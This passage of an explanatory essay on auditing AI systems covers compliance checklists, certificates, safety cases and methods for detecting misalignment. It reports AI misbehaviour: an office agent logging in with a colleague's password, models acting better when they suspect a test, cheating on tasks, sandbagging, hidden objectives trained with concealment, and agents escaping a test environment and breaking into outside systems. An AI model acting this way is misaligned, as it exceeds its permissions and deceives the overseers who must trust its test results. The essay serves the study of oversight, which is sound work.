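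The Code's drafting history supports the same conclusion. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, reports that early drafts also named the infringement of fundamental rights as a systemic risk. The final version dropped it from the list that developers must always assess, although they must still consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks. Auditors have far more ready-made tools for discrimination than for loss of control, which is on the final list, so the availability of tools clearly didn't decide what the drafters included, though listing a risk doesn't ensure that it gets measured.

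It is hard to tell whether the Code then changed what developers measured. It came out in July 2025 and Petri followed in October, so either could explain any increase in tests for deception after that. The Code also requires "state-of-the-art" evaluations, so a new tool can change what a developer must do without any change in the text, which makes law and tools partly the same explanation.

The strongest evidence on the other side is that a lack of agreed methods held up the high-risk duties. Late technical standards helped push back their start in the eight sensitive areas by 16 months. Opponents of the Illinois bill similarly argued that an audit duty was premature without certified auditors, audit methods or accepted safety standards. Illinois passed the bill anyway, and NYU Stern expects the duty to create the missing expertise and methods. New York had dropped a similar requirement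 after months of negotiation in which the industry had a lot of influence.

If scope decides what is measured, people who audit agents should already measure unauthorised actions, whatever the law requires. Singapore's assurance pilot included agents but had no category for unauthorised action. This is only slight evidence that scope isn't the complete explanation, because just three of the pilot's applications were agents.

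If access and money determine what gets measured, the people with the most of both should measure the most, and they do. Anthropic could search its own transcripts, while most outside evaluators have only black-box access. But developers may also have a stronger motive to measure, since they have to answer for what their models do, and we can't tell from the record how much of the difference is due to motive and how much to access and money.

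Law and scope seem to explain what compliance audits measure better than tools do, while access and money seem to best explain what developers test in their own models. Tools have a clearer influence when an auditor or developer has to choose a particular number. None of this evidence is strong. It comes from a handful of cases in which laws, tools and the systems themselves were all changing at once, and much of it concerns what people wrote in rules and guides rather than what they measured.

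Illinois may allow a better test because its audit requirement won't cover frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less. These developers train models above the same computing threshold as the larger ones and can download the same tools. Suppose that 3 of 6 large developers publish a test for unauthorised actions in 2027 and all 6 do so in 2028, while the number among 6 smaller developers rises from 2 to 3. New tools could explain a rise of about one company in each group. The law might well explain the other two large developers, but so might their bigger budgets. With groups this small, one company's change of policy could also account for half of the difference between them.

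## Does a completed compliance checklist show that a system is safe?

A completed checklist does not by itself show that a system is safe. It shows that a company has answered every item and, if an auditor has checked the answers, that the company has documents to support them. It is evidence of how the system behaves only where an item requires a relevant test.

### What a "Yes" means in AI Verify

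Singapore's AI Verify framework has more than a hundred process checks under 11 principles. Each principle has outcomes to achieve, processes for achieving them, and a description of the evidence that would show the company has carried out each process. The company answers Yes, No or Not Applicable to each check. AI Verify Foundation's *Complete Process Checklist* defines "Yes" as meaning that the company has implemented the criterion and has documentary evidence.

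A company can complete the checklist without meeting most of the criteria. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) illustrates a finished report with an imaginary lender whose model predicts which applicants will default. The lender "has completed" an older list of 85 checks, with 32 answers of Yes, 29 of No and 24 of Not Applicable. The summary also counts all three technical tests as successfully run, although the model's accuracy fell from 50% to 26% when the software altered the data. The report flags the drop as large and the 29 missing processes as potential risks, but a customer who hears only that the lender completed the checklist would not know about either.

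Check 10.3.1, a typical example, requires the company to define people's role in overseeing and controlling the system, such as whether someone approves each decision or only steps in when something goes wrong. AI Verify Foundation suggests an internal document that sets out this role, such as a procedure manual, as evidence. The document can include escalation routes, such as sending high-risk systems to a management committee for approval before launch.

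Suppose the company with the office agent writes in its manual that a team leader reviews the agent's activity every Friday and can suspend it. An auditor reads the page and correctly accepts the answer of Yes. The auditor now knows that the company has put someone in charge, but not whether the team leader does the reviews, whether the activity report includes logins, or whether the agent keeps to its own account. The page would be the same whether the agent never misused a password or misused one in 3% of its tasks.

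Some other checks come closer to covering this case. Check 5.11.1 covers monitoring a system's outputs and behaviour after launch, with log files as possible evidence. It mentions anomalous behaviour that might indicate "intrusions, compromise, or data drift". A login with a colleague's password is anomalous, but a reviewer using that list would probably suspect an intruder before the agent. Check 5.5.1 suggests controls on what the AI can access, and strict controls might keep the agent out of old emails that contain passwords.

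Only five checks require figures from technical tools: those for explainability, robustness, fairness, harmful output in general and harmful output about particular people or groups. For the robustness check, a perturbation test, the company adds noise to the data, or typing errors and synonyms to the prompts, and compares the scores. The checklist therefore includes the older toolkit's method but no test of whether an agent stays within its permissions.

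### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages its AI work. *ISO 42001 explained*, from the certification body DQS, describes an independent two-stage audit followed by periodic surveillance. Certificates from SQS, another certifier, last three years, with a surveillance audit every year, according to its *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*.

AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) matches the controls in ISO/IEC 42001 to its own checks. The controls include an AI policy, a way for staff to report concerns, impact assessments, event logs and communication of incidents. One control covers verification and validation, so an auditor will expect the company to have a process for testing its systems. But the standard doesn't specify how often an agent may misuse a password before the agent fails. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC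 42001* similarly distinguishes the standard, which is mainly about organisational practices, from the EU AI Act, which is about individual systems.

Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate in January 2025 and described it as independent validation that the company had a framework to identify, assess and mitigate potential risks. The password incident came a year later. It doesn't contradict the certificate, which was no guarantee that a model would never do this. Finding and publishing such incidents is roughly what a management system is for, but Anthropic took until August to find this one. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the certified system contributed to the discovery or the delay.

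Companies can present certificates in ways that blur the distinction. Salesforce calls its certificate covering Agentforce, its product for building agents, "a big deal for Agentforce customers" and says the certificate demonstrates the quality of its AI practices. A customer in a hurry could easily mistake the certificate for a test result for the agents.

### Twelve automated checkers

Many small companies can't afford a lawyer to tell them which parts of the EU AI Act apply to them, so they use free online checkers. One checker had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) published the first systematic study of these tools, *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*. They collected 45 checkers in September 2025 and kept 12 after screening for public access, popularity and use of the final legal text. Of the 12, eight are questionnaires,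 including one from the European Commission, two are chatbots, and two analyse technical material such as benchmark results or model documentation.

The researchers invented six cases, including software that screens CVs, a shop's chatbot and an email spam filter. They put each case through all eight questionnaires, which gave them 48 reports. Two of the researchers also examined which of 18 articles of the Act each of the 12 checkers covered.

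| Requirement of the EU AI Act | Checkers that cover it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5); high-risk classification (Article 6) | 10 each |
| Transparency towards users (Article 50); classification of general-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 51) | 9 each |
| Duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 55) | 6 |
| Risk management, data governance, technical documentation, information for deployers, human oversight (Articles 9, 10, 11, 13 and 14) | 5 each |
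| Record-keeping (Article 12); accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | 4 each |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27); registration (Article 49) | 3 each |

None of the eight questionnaires covers Article 15, which sets the Act's rules on adversarial examples. Tao and colleagues explain that a few questions can establish whether a system falls into a high-risk area, while the later duties require evidence about data, logs and security. They add that some checkers are meant only to classify systems, so low coverage isn't always a defect. It becomes one when a user mistakes the classification for a full assessment.

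They also found errors in the tools. One questionnaire treated any real-time biometric identification as prohibited, although the ban covers only law enforcement in public places, so a user with a lawful private system had to answer inaccurately to continue. A chatbot wrongly classified a system as prohibited when running on GPT-4o, but correctly classified the same system as high-risk when running on GPT-5. In another conversation, a checker changed its answer from prohibited to high-risk because the user objected. None of the 12 tools visibly checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent.

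The reports were often vague. On average, 65% of a report's sentences contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely". Of the 220 sentences with words such as "must" or "should", 168 gave no instruction that a user could follow, though most of those stated a legal duty. Some hedging is reasonable, since the law often depends on facts the checker doesn't have.

Tao and colleagues give no error rate, because they didn't establish the correct legal answer for every output. None of their six cases was an agent, so the study can't show how the checkers would handle one. They conclude that the tools are useful only for early orientation and may give users a false sense of compliance.

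### Rituals of verification and audit washing

The suspicion that audits can reassure people without informing them predates AI audits. Michael Power's *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1999, first published 1997) traced the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability. Organisations responded by formalising their work so that auditors could check it, and their internal control systems took on a public role. Power argued that people expect more of audits than auditors can deliver, and that audits often have harmful side effects on the organisations they examine.

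An ISO/IEC 42001 audit fits this account fairly well, since the auditor mainly examines the company's system for controlling its AI. As a side effect, a company with two safety engineers might have them spend a month writing policies for the auditor instead of building a decoy server to test the agent. Power (2021), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, later described how such work can sustain itself, because people who produce records for auditors become disposed to keep producing them. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, presents that model as an answer to critics of the book.

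Power's account doesn't require anyone to be dishonest, but the term "audit washing" is closer to an accusation. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu used it in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), by analogy with greenwashing, for inadequate audits that falsely assure people that a company complies with laws or norms. They wanted anyone who relies on an audit to know who conducted it, what the auditor examined, why, and by what standard. If the office agent's developer advertised it as "independently audited" after an auditor had read the page about Friday reviews, anyone who asked those questions would quickly find the problem.

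*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared audits in finance, health and environmental regulation and concluded that audits alone are unlikely to make the people behind algorithms accountable. It put more weight on the institutions around an audit, which a better checklist wouldn't change.

### Careless answers and missing questions

Critics of checklists argue that companies fill them in carelessly. They also argue that even a carefully completed checklist can't reveal a risk it doesn't list.

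Auditors and regulators have familiar ways to deal with carelessness. An outside auditor can ask for the last ten Friday reviews as well as the manual, and a regulator can fine a company that made the reviews up. It is unclear how common the problem is. Tao and colleagues describe how a user could omit facts or reword answers until a checker gives a lower risk category, but they didn't measure how many users do this.

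More careful auditors wouldn't fix a checklist that omits a risk. AI Verify's checks don't mention deception by the system, evasion of oversight, or actions beyond the system's permissions, so an honest company could answer every item correctly while its agent did all three. Someone could add these items. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a cross-government testing framework, already includes testing agents for reward hacking (gaming the specified goal) and for working human override mechanisms. But whoever writes a list has to think of a risk before adding it. Anthropic's list of forbidden actions, for example, didn't cover the Philadelphia police form.

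AI Verify does have some open-ended checks, which qualify the claim about missing items. Check 4.3.1 recommends red-teaming and similar exercises to identify possible failures. Under check 4.7.1, companies record the risks they can't measure and explain why they tolerate them. A conscientious company might write there that it has no reliable way to tell whether its agent deceives users, and an auditor would learn more from that sentence than from most of the other answers. A search for unknown failures might also uncover a missing risk, but a company could answer Yes whether it spent three months or an afternoon searching, so the answer doesn't show how good the search was.

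### The case for checklists

Completing a checklist can take much less time than reading transcripts. If each of 106 checks took half an hour, a company would need 53 hours. In the earlier example, reading the transcripts of enough runs to catch a misuse that occurs once in 1,000 tasks took 750 hours. For a small company, the alternative to a checklist may be no assessment at all.

A fixed list also lets readers compare companies and see what each has left out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 developers' safety frameworks criterion by criterion. Seven scored 0% on the involvement of internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also 0%. Someone reading one framework at a time could easily miss these omissions. The same study found that discretionary wording limits what regulators can verify. A specific item, such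 as whether the company has a document naming the person who can suspend the agent, is easier to enforce because it has a yes-or-no answer.

Perhaps the best argument for checklists is that they produce records. AI Verify's checks call for version histories, stored inputs and outputs, and logs of access to the systems where the AI runs. Deeper tests need this material, and Anthropic could find the January incident only because it had kept transcripts. But the records have to suit the question. If the office agent logs in with a colleague's password, an ordinary access log will show the colleague's name. The auditor would also need a record of the agent's commands to see that it was the agent who logged in.

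Power's later model, from 2021, gives the defenders some support. It shows that auditing doesn't necessarily undermine the values it is meant to protect and may even strengthen them. Defenders don't have to claim that a checklist can replace tests. IMDA calls well-designed tests "foundational" and warns that without them "assurance claims will lack credibility".

### The safety case as an alternative

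A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators have long required safety cases for hazardous installations such as offshore oil platforms. The developer has to state what it believes about the system and why the evidence supports that belief. Part of a safety case for the office agent might look like this.

| Part | Content |
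|---|---|
| Claim | In this company's office work, the agent logs in with an account it was not given in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks |
| Evidence | 3,000 test tasks, many with locked files and passwords in old emails; a log that the agent can't alter; no unauthorised logins |
| Argument | If the true rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, the chance of seeing no cases in 3,000 tasks would be at most 5%. The test tasks resemble real work, so the result should carry over |
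| Strongest counter-argument | The agent may have recognised the test and behaved better than it would at work |

More tests of the same kind wouldn't answer that counter-argument, because 30,000 clean runs could have the same explanation. The developer might do better to change the system. If the company required a physical security key for every staff account and gave the agent none, a stolen password would be useless on its own, and the safety argument would depend much less on how the agent behaves. A colleague might still leave a browser logged in, and the developer would have to deal with that too.

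An auditor can accept the answer to check 10.3.1 without considering any of this, but a reviewer of the safety case has to decide whether the evidence supports the claim, which takes more skill and time. Two companies' safety cases may also have so little in common that a regulator can't compare them. And safety cases can omit risks, just as checklists can. A developer who makes a sound case about logins may never have considered whether the agent lies about its work.

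Some safety engineers object that safety cases invite confirmation bias. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook the rest. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. The people who prepared it already assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and the work had become a tick-box exercise.

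Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, and to call them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would think about danger. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who also defend safety cases, proposed in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) that writers search for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim or the argument for it, and deal with each one. For the office agent, the recognised test and the open browser are both defeaters. The company could also pay an independent tester to spend a week trying to get the agent to misuse a password. Looking for defeaters partly answers Leveson's objection, since she wanted engineers to look for ways a system could be unsafe.

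It works only if the critic is independent and informed enough to find a real flaw. METR's review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report came close to this arrangement, but METR still depended on Anthropic for much of the evidence.

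## What would an audit need in order to detect misalignment?

An audit would need a precise claim about how the system behaves, realistic tasks with tools, access to more than inputs and outputs, and a determined attempt to elicit the bad behaviour. The auditor would also have to examine the organisation behind the system and repeat the audit when the system changes. Hidden aims are especially hard to find. When researchers planted known behaviours in models and used an automated auditor to look for them, it failed about four times in ten even with the best tool they tried.

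### A claim that a test could contradict

Auditors can test narrow claims about a system, but not whether it is "aligned". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its main argument about misalignment into eight claims. Claim 2 is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and claim 3 is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Four narrower claims support claim 3, including one based on the company's own alignment assessment. A reader who doubts the conclusion can look for the claim that seems weakest.

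A test can contradict a claim that uses words such as "low" or "unlikely" only if the claim defines them with a number, such as the limit of 1 in 1,000 tasks in the office agent's safety case.

Google DeepMind argued from test results that a model lacked the situational awareness and stealth it would need for scheming, which means pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. Outside reviewers objected in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that the boundaries of the tested system were unclear, since a deployed version might have other tools or more accumulated context. They also noted that the tests showed behaviour on particular tasks, while DeepMind claimed the model lacked an internal ability. In their view, black-box behavioural tests alone can't support a high-stakes decision to deploy.

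### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the office agent misuses a password in a share p of its tasks. If the test runs are independent, the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. After 300 clean runs, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the agent misuses a password in less than about 1% of tasks. A 1% rate would mean 10,000 misuses in a million tasks, so 300 clean runs can't distinguish zero misuses at that scale from several thousand.

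The auditor has to double the number of runs to halve the bound. Ruling out a rate as low as one in 23,500, as in Anthropic's first review of its cybersecurity exercises, would take about 70,000 clean runs.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses another way to value a clean result, which is how far it should change someone's mind. A reader might start out thinking a model is equally likely to give harmful answers to 1% or 0.5% of prompts. After clean answers to all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, the reader should put the chance of the higher rate at about 7%. But if the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers the chance of the higher one only from 50% to 44%. Kaur calculates that for harms rarer than about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 clean trials wouldn't halve the odds of the higher rate against one half as high.

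Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. That seems right, and it is a more useful criticism than calling benchmarks worthless. But both calculations assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is probably testing it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British institute AISI, reports that in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) also reports this figure.

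In the worst case, a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test. Only about 12 of 300 clean runs would then show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. The upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour in such runs would be about 22% instead of 1%. (The 3/n shortcut gives 25%, but it is rough for such a small n.) The auditor would need about 7,500 runs to get back to 1%. If the model suspected a test every time, no number of runs would be enough.

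A model can also consider the possibility that it is being tested and then do what it would have done anyway. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a blog post by cheema (2026), examines some information on this from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools, which read a model's internal calculations, reviewed transcripts of an automated audit. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. The figures for three other Claude models were between 32% and 36%. According to cheema, the card offers little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, so readers don't know how much to discount the good results.

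*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a blog post by peralice (2026), tested whether models behave differently when told they are being evaluated. It gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat, with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while the older Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% and 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one obviously artificial environment, and peralice describes it as very tentative. Still, an auditor who saw only the 7% figure would have underestimated how often Fable 5.2 cheated without the line by a factor of nearly five.

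The same doubt applies to comparisons between models. After Mythos 5 attacked a real developer's project during a British test in July, newer models behaved better in later experiments. Either better training or awareness of the test could produce a clean result, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which caused the improvement.

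Researchers also measure evaluation awareness in several ways. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six methods on open models and found that their results barely correlated. For example, a model may represent the idea of a test internally without acting on it. An auditor therefore can't treat the 96% and the 43% as measurements of the same quantity.

An audit should count bad behaviour against a model even when the model suspects it is being tested. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour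 as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Auditors can reduce evaluation awareness by making tests more like real work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that rates of evaluation awareness in simulated deployment were generally similar to those in real use, while rates in traditional tests varied a lot. An outside auditor would probably need the developer's help to build such a simulation, because the developer knows what customers ask for.

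An auditor can also use steering, which adds a pattern of activity to the model's internal calculations, to weaken the model's sense that it is being tested. Steering requires white-box access, and Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators should have such access partly for this reason. A model may also recognise a test without writing this down, so an auditor who reads only its reasoning could miss it. But steering has side effects. In one of the open models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, it also changed how often attacks on the model succeeded, so an auditor couldn't assume that only the awareness had changed.

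### Testing auditors on a known fault

To learn whether an auditing method works, researchers need to test it on a model whose flaw they already know. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and to conceal it, then had four teams investigate without telling them what it was. Three teams found the objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model did not. This evidence comes from only four teams and one model, and nobody can repeat the exercise with people who already know the answer.

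Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. They built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, so each behaviour appears in four models. One behaviour is flattery. Another is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and a third is cheating on impossible programming problems and presenting the result as a complete solution. The experiment worked like this:

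1. The researchers took an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and trained the behaviour into it. They used either chats that demonstrated the behaviour or invented documents that described it.
2. They trained the model not to confess. One version of this training used only examples of good concealment, and a tougher version also penalised confessions.
3. An investigator agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned the model and then made ten predictions about the hidden behaviour.
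4. A judge model checked whether any of the ten was right. The researchers repeated the investigation 16 times for each model and set of tools.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The researchers then added one tool at a time. Three of the tools changed how the agent sampled the model's text. They let it have the model continue raw text outside the chat format, write the user's next message, or continue an answer the agent had begun. Each also came in a version with a helper model, which wrote many varied prompts, ran them all and gave the agent the results.

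| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing a begun answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

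The three best tools need only black-box access. Tools that read or change the model's internals helped most on the easiest models, where five such tools averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the tougher training against confession, these tools made the agent perform slightly worse on average.

The right tool could make a large difference for particular behaviours. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only in discussions of specific legislation. The agent succeeded on one of these models in 1 of 16 runs when it could only chat with it. Adding a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into recognisable topics raised this to 8, because the agent saw topics such as AI governance and then asked about policy. With two of the helper tools, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

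Good evidence often didn't lead to a finding, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap and attribute to three causes. First, agents didn't use the tools enough. In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw text continuation without a helper, the agent never tried it. Second, some tools distracted agents. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and models steered towards honesty confessed to faults they didn't have. Third, agents misread the evidence. One model became much more peppy as a conversation went on, and the summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

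Human auditors could easily make the same mistakes. If a firm buys an interpretability tool but gives its staff no time to learn it, its audits may be no better than before, and might be worse.

How the researchers trained a model mattered about as much as the choice of tool. Average success across tools was 51.3% for the easiest kind of model and 22.2% for the hardest. On the hardest kind, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which kind a naturally misaligned model would resemble.

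These figures probably overstate how well an auditor would do in practice. The agent knew that a behaviour had been planted, and it wasn't penalised if nine of its ten predictions were wrong. A real auditor wouldn't know whether there was anything to find, and could do a company real harm with nine false accusations. The researchers also warn that narrow training of this kind may leave clearer traces than misalignment that develops more diffusely. On the other hand, Haiku 4.5 is a fairly small model, and a stronger investigator might use the same tools better.

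The 14 behaviours are mostly about what a model says, and none involves an agent logging in with someone else's password. Compliance auditors would learn more about their own methods from a similar set of agents with planted habits like that one.

### Stronger attempts to draw the behaviour out

The helper models improved the results because they tried many different prompts, and Kaur's calculations help explain why this kind of effort can provide more evidence than a bigger benchmark. Suppose a testing method draws harmful behaviour out of 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones. If it draws none out of a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. An auditor using a fixed set of prompts to tell whether a model's harm rate is 0.1% or 0.05% would need about 4,400 harmless answers to shift the odds by as much.

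But if the method also succeeds against 85% of safe models, its failure cuts the odds by only a factor of 1.5. An auditor who reports that an attack "succeeds 90% of the time" therefore also needs to report how often it succeeds against safe models. Kaur's percentages are illustrative, but researchers could measure the real ones for a given method by trying it on models with a planted behaviour and on similar models without one.

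AISI looked for sabotage of research in three Anthropic models and found none, but it cautioned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. Even a strong audit would miss such a model if the opportunities it offered for sabotage seemed unlikely to succeed.

Auditors usually notice something odd and follow it up rather than work through a fixed list. Ordinary statistical tests don't allow for this, because an auditor who keeps checking the results until one is "significant" will eventually get one by luck. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by treating the audit as a series of bets.

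Suppose a company claims that its agent behaves properly at least 95% of the time in every sizeable group of tasks. The auditor starts with £1 and bets that in some group the agent behaves properly less often, say 80% of the time. Each run in which the agent misbehaves multiplies the stake by 0.20/0.05 = 4, and each clean run multiplies it by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. If the company's claim is true, the chance that the stake ever reaches £20 is at most 5%, whichever tasks the auditor picks and whenever the auditor stops. An auditor who tries eight tasks with locked files and sees the agent misbehave in three has 4³ × 0.84⁵, or about £27, which is above £20, and can reject the claim.

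Passing such an audit proves less than failing it. The auditor places a second bet, against the hypothesis that their search will lead to a failing group. Winning that bet shows only that this search, with this budget, did not find one. The result supports a claim about the whole system only if the search method would eventually find any failing group, and Zhou and colleagues warn against making such claims based on a weak auditor.

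The method also covers only groups above a minimum size that the auditor chooses. If that minimum is 1% of all tasks, the guarantee doesn't cover a failure confined to one task in 23,500. The auditor can't estimate the average failure rate either, because they sought out hard cases. Zhou and colleagues sometimes reached a conclusion with as few as 20 observations, but that is too few to rule out a rare catastrophe.

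### What more access buys

Some experiments suggest that black-box access is not enough to detect misalignment, although AuditBench might seem to suggest otherwise. In 2025, AISI ran an auditing game to test ten methods of detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. According to a summary by Sheshadri and colleagues, black-box access was insufficient to identify the sandbagging models.

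Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how access, data and computing power trade off against each other. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors on three audit tasks, then varied how much of the audited model each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was.

| Task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a gap in treatment between two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger auditor |
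| Detect a developer's manipulation of audit evidence | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to internals, especially the early layers |
| Detect lies in a model's replies | Four large language models | Access to one internal layer; queries and size helped modestly |

A fairness auditor without white-box access may therefore be able to compensate with more queries. An auditor looking for lies probably needs some access to the model's internals, but may not need full access. On kinds of lies the auditor had not trained on, more access didn't always help, but a larger auditor still did better.

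These results can help auditors negotiate for resources, but they are only a rough guide to how much an audit needs. The lie detectors had at most 30,000 parameters, far fewer than current models have, and a better method might achieve more with the same resources. None of the tasks involved an agent acting over many steps, though Goyal and colleagues suggest extending their framework to logs and documentation.

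One account of a recent investigation shows how little access an outsider may get even after a serious incident. OpenAI's agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance, couldn't query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from the report. They could still report useful facts under these limits, but they could hardly have established that nothing similar had happened elsewhere.

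### The organisation, and what happens after the audit

A test of a model can't show whether its developer would notice a failure or act on it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, its safety decisions and the models it uses only internally. A model that never reaches customers can still do damage inside the company. In the office example, an auditor would ask what happened the last time the team leader tried to suspend the agent.

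Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

- **Level 1** is the peak of current practice. Outsiders do some testing with limited access, rely heavily on what the company tells them, and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- **Level 2** gives auditors more non-public information, so they depend less on the company's statements and can assess risks across the organisation.
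- **Level 3** requires auditors to take still less on trust. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at this level.
- **Level 4** would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, describes it as "treaty grade", meaning good enough for international agreements. It isn't feasible yet either.

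They recommend Level 1 for frontier AI generally and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The levels describe how far readers can trust an audit's conclusions, not how safe the system is, so a Level 2 audit could conclude with good reason that an agent is dangerous.

An audit's result can also become invalid when the developer changes the model, the instructions or the agent's permissions. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and want the conclusion to lapse automatically when one of those assumptions no longer holds. Auditors would periodically review matters that change slowly, such as governance, respond to events such as a new release or a serious incident, and use software to continuously monitor the parts of the system that change quickly.

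The office agent's 300 clean runs might no longer be good evidence of how it behaves once someone gives it access to the payroll. Repeating all 300 after every small change would be wasteful, so the auditor and the company could agree beforehand which changes require a full repeat and which need only a short check. Fable's cheating rates suggest that a new model version should usually require a full repeat, because version 5.2 reacted to the mention of a benchmark while 5.1 barely did.

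*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an agent's bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than expected. A company that has promised its auditor continuous monitoring of an agent should therefore also test whether the monitor still works.

### Secrecy, security, cost and staff

Developers have good reasons to limit what auditors see. Model weights and training methods are valuable trade secrets, and transcripts may contain customers' private data. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms. A few auditors could read the most sensitive files on the company's premises. The board, and sometimes a regulator, could receive the full report, while the public received a summary. These measures would address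 most of the developers' concerns, but the public would still have to trust whoever decides what to leave out of the summary.

Security is a more serious concern, because a thief could break in through an auditor's account. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, identify seven kinds of risk, including model theft, stolen credentials, accidental exposure and access that continues after the work ends. Their report, which Google supported, matches these risks against six types of access, from simple queries to model internals and training data. They recommend limiting how long evaluators have access and assigning each safeguard to the developer, the evaluator or both. They also recommend giving evaluators only the access they need, so an auditor who needs only the office agent's logs wouldn't also receive the weights.

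The cost of an audit depends heavily on the claim it has to support. Checking that an agent misuses passwords in less than 1% of tasks takes about 300 runs with no misuse, which many companies could afford. Lowering the limit to 0.01% takes 30,000, and few companies could pay people to read that many transcripts. Adaptive tests and better elicitation can find a common failure much sooner, but ruling out a rare one is still expensive. For the rarest and worst harms, restrictions such as the security key for staff accounts may be a better use of the money.

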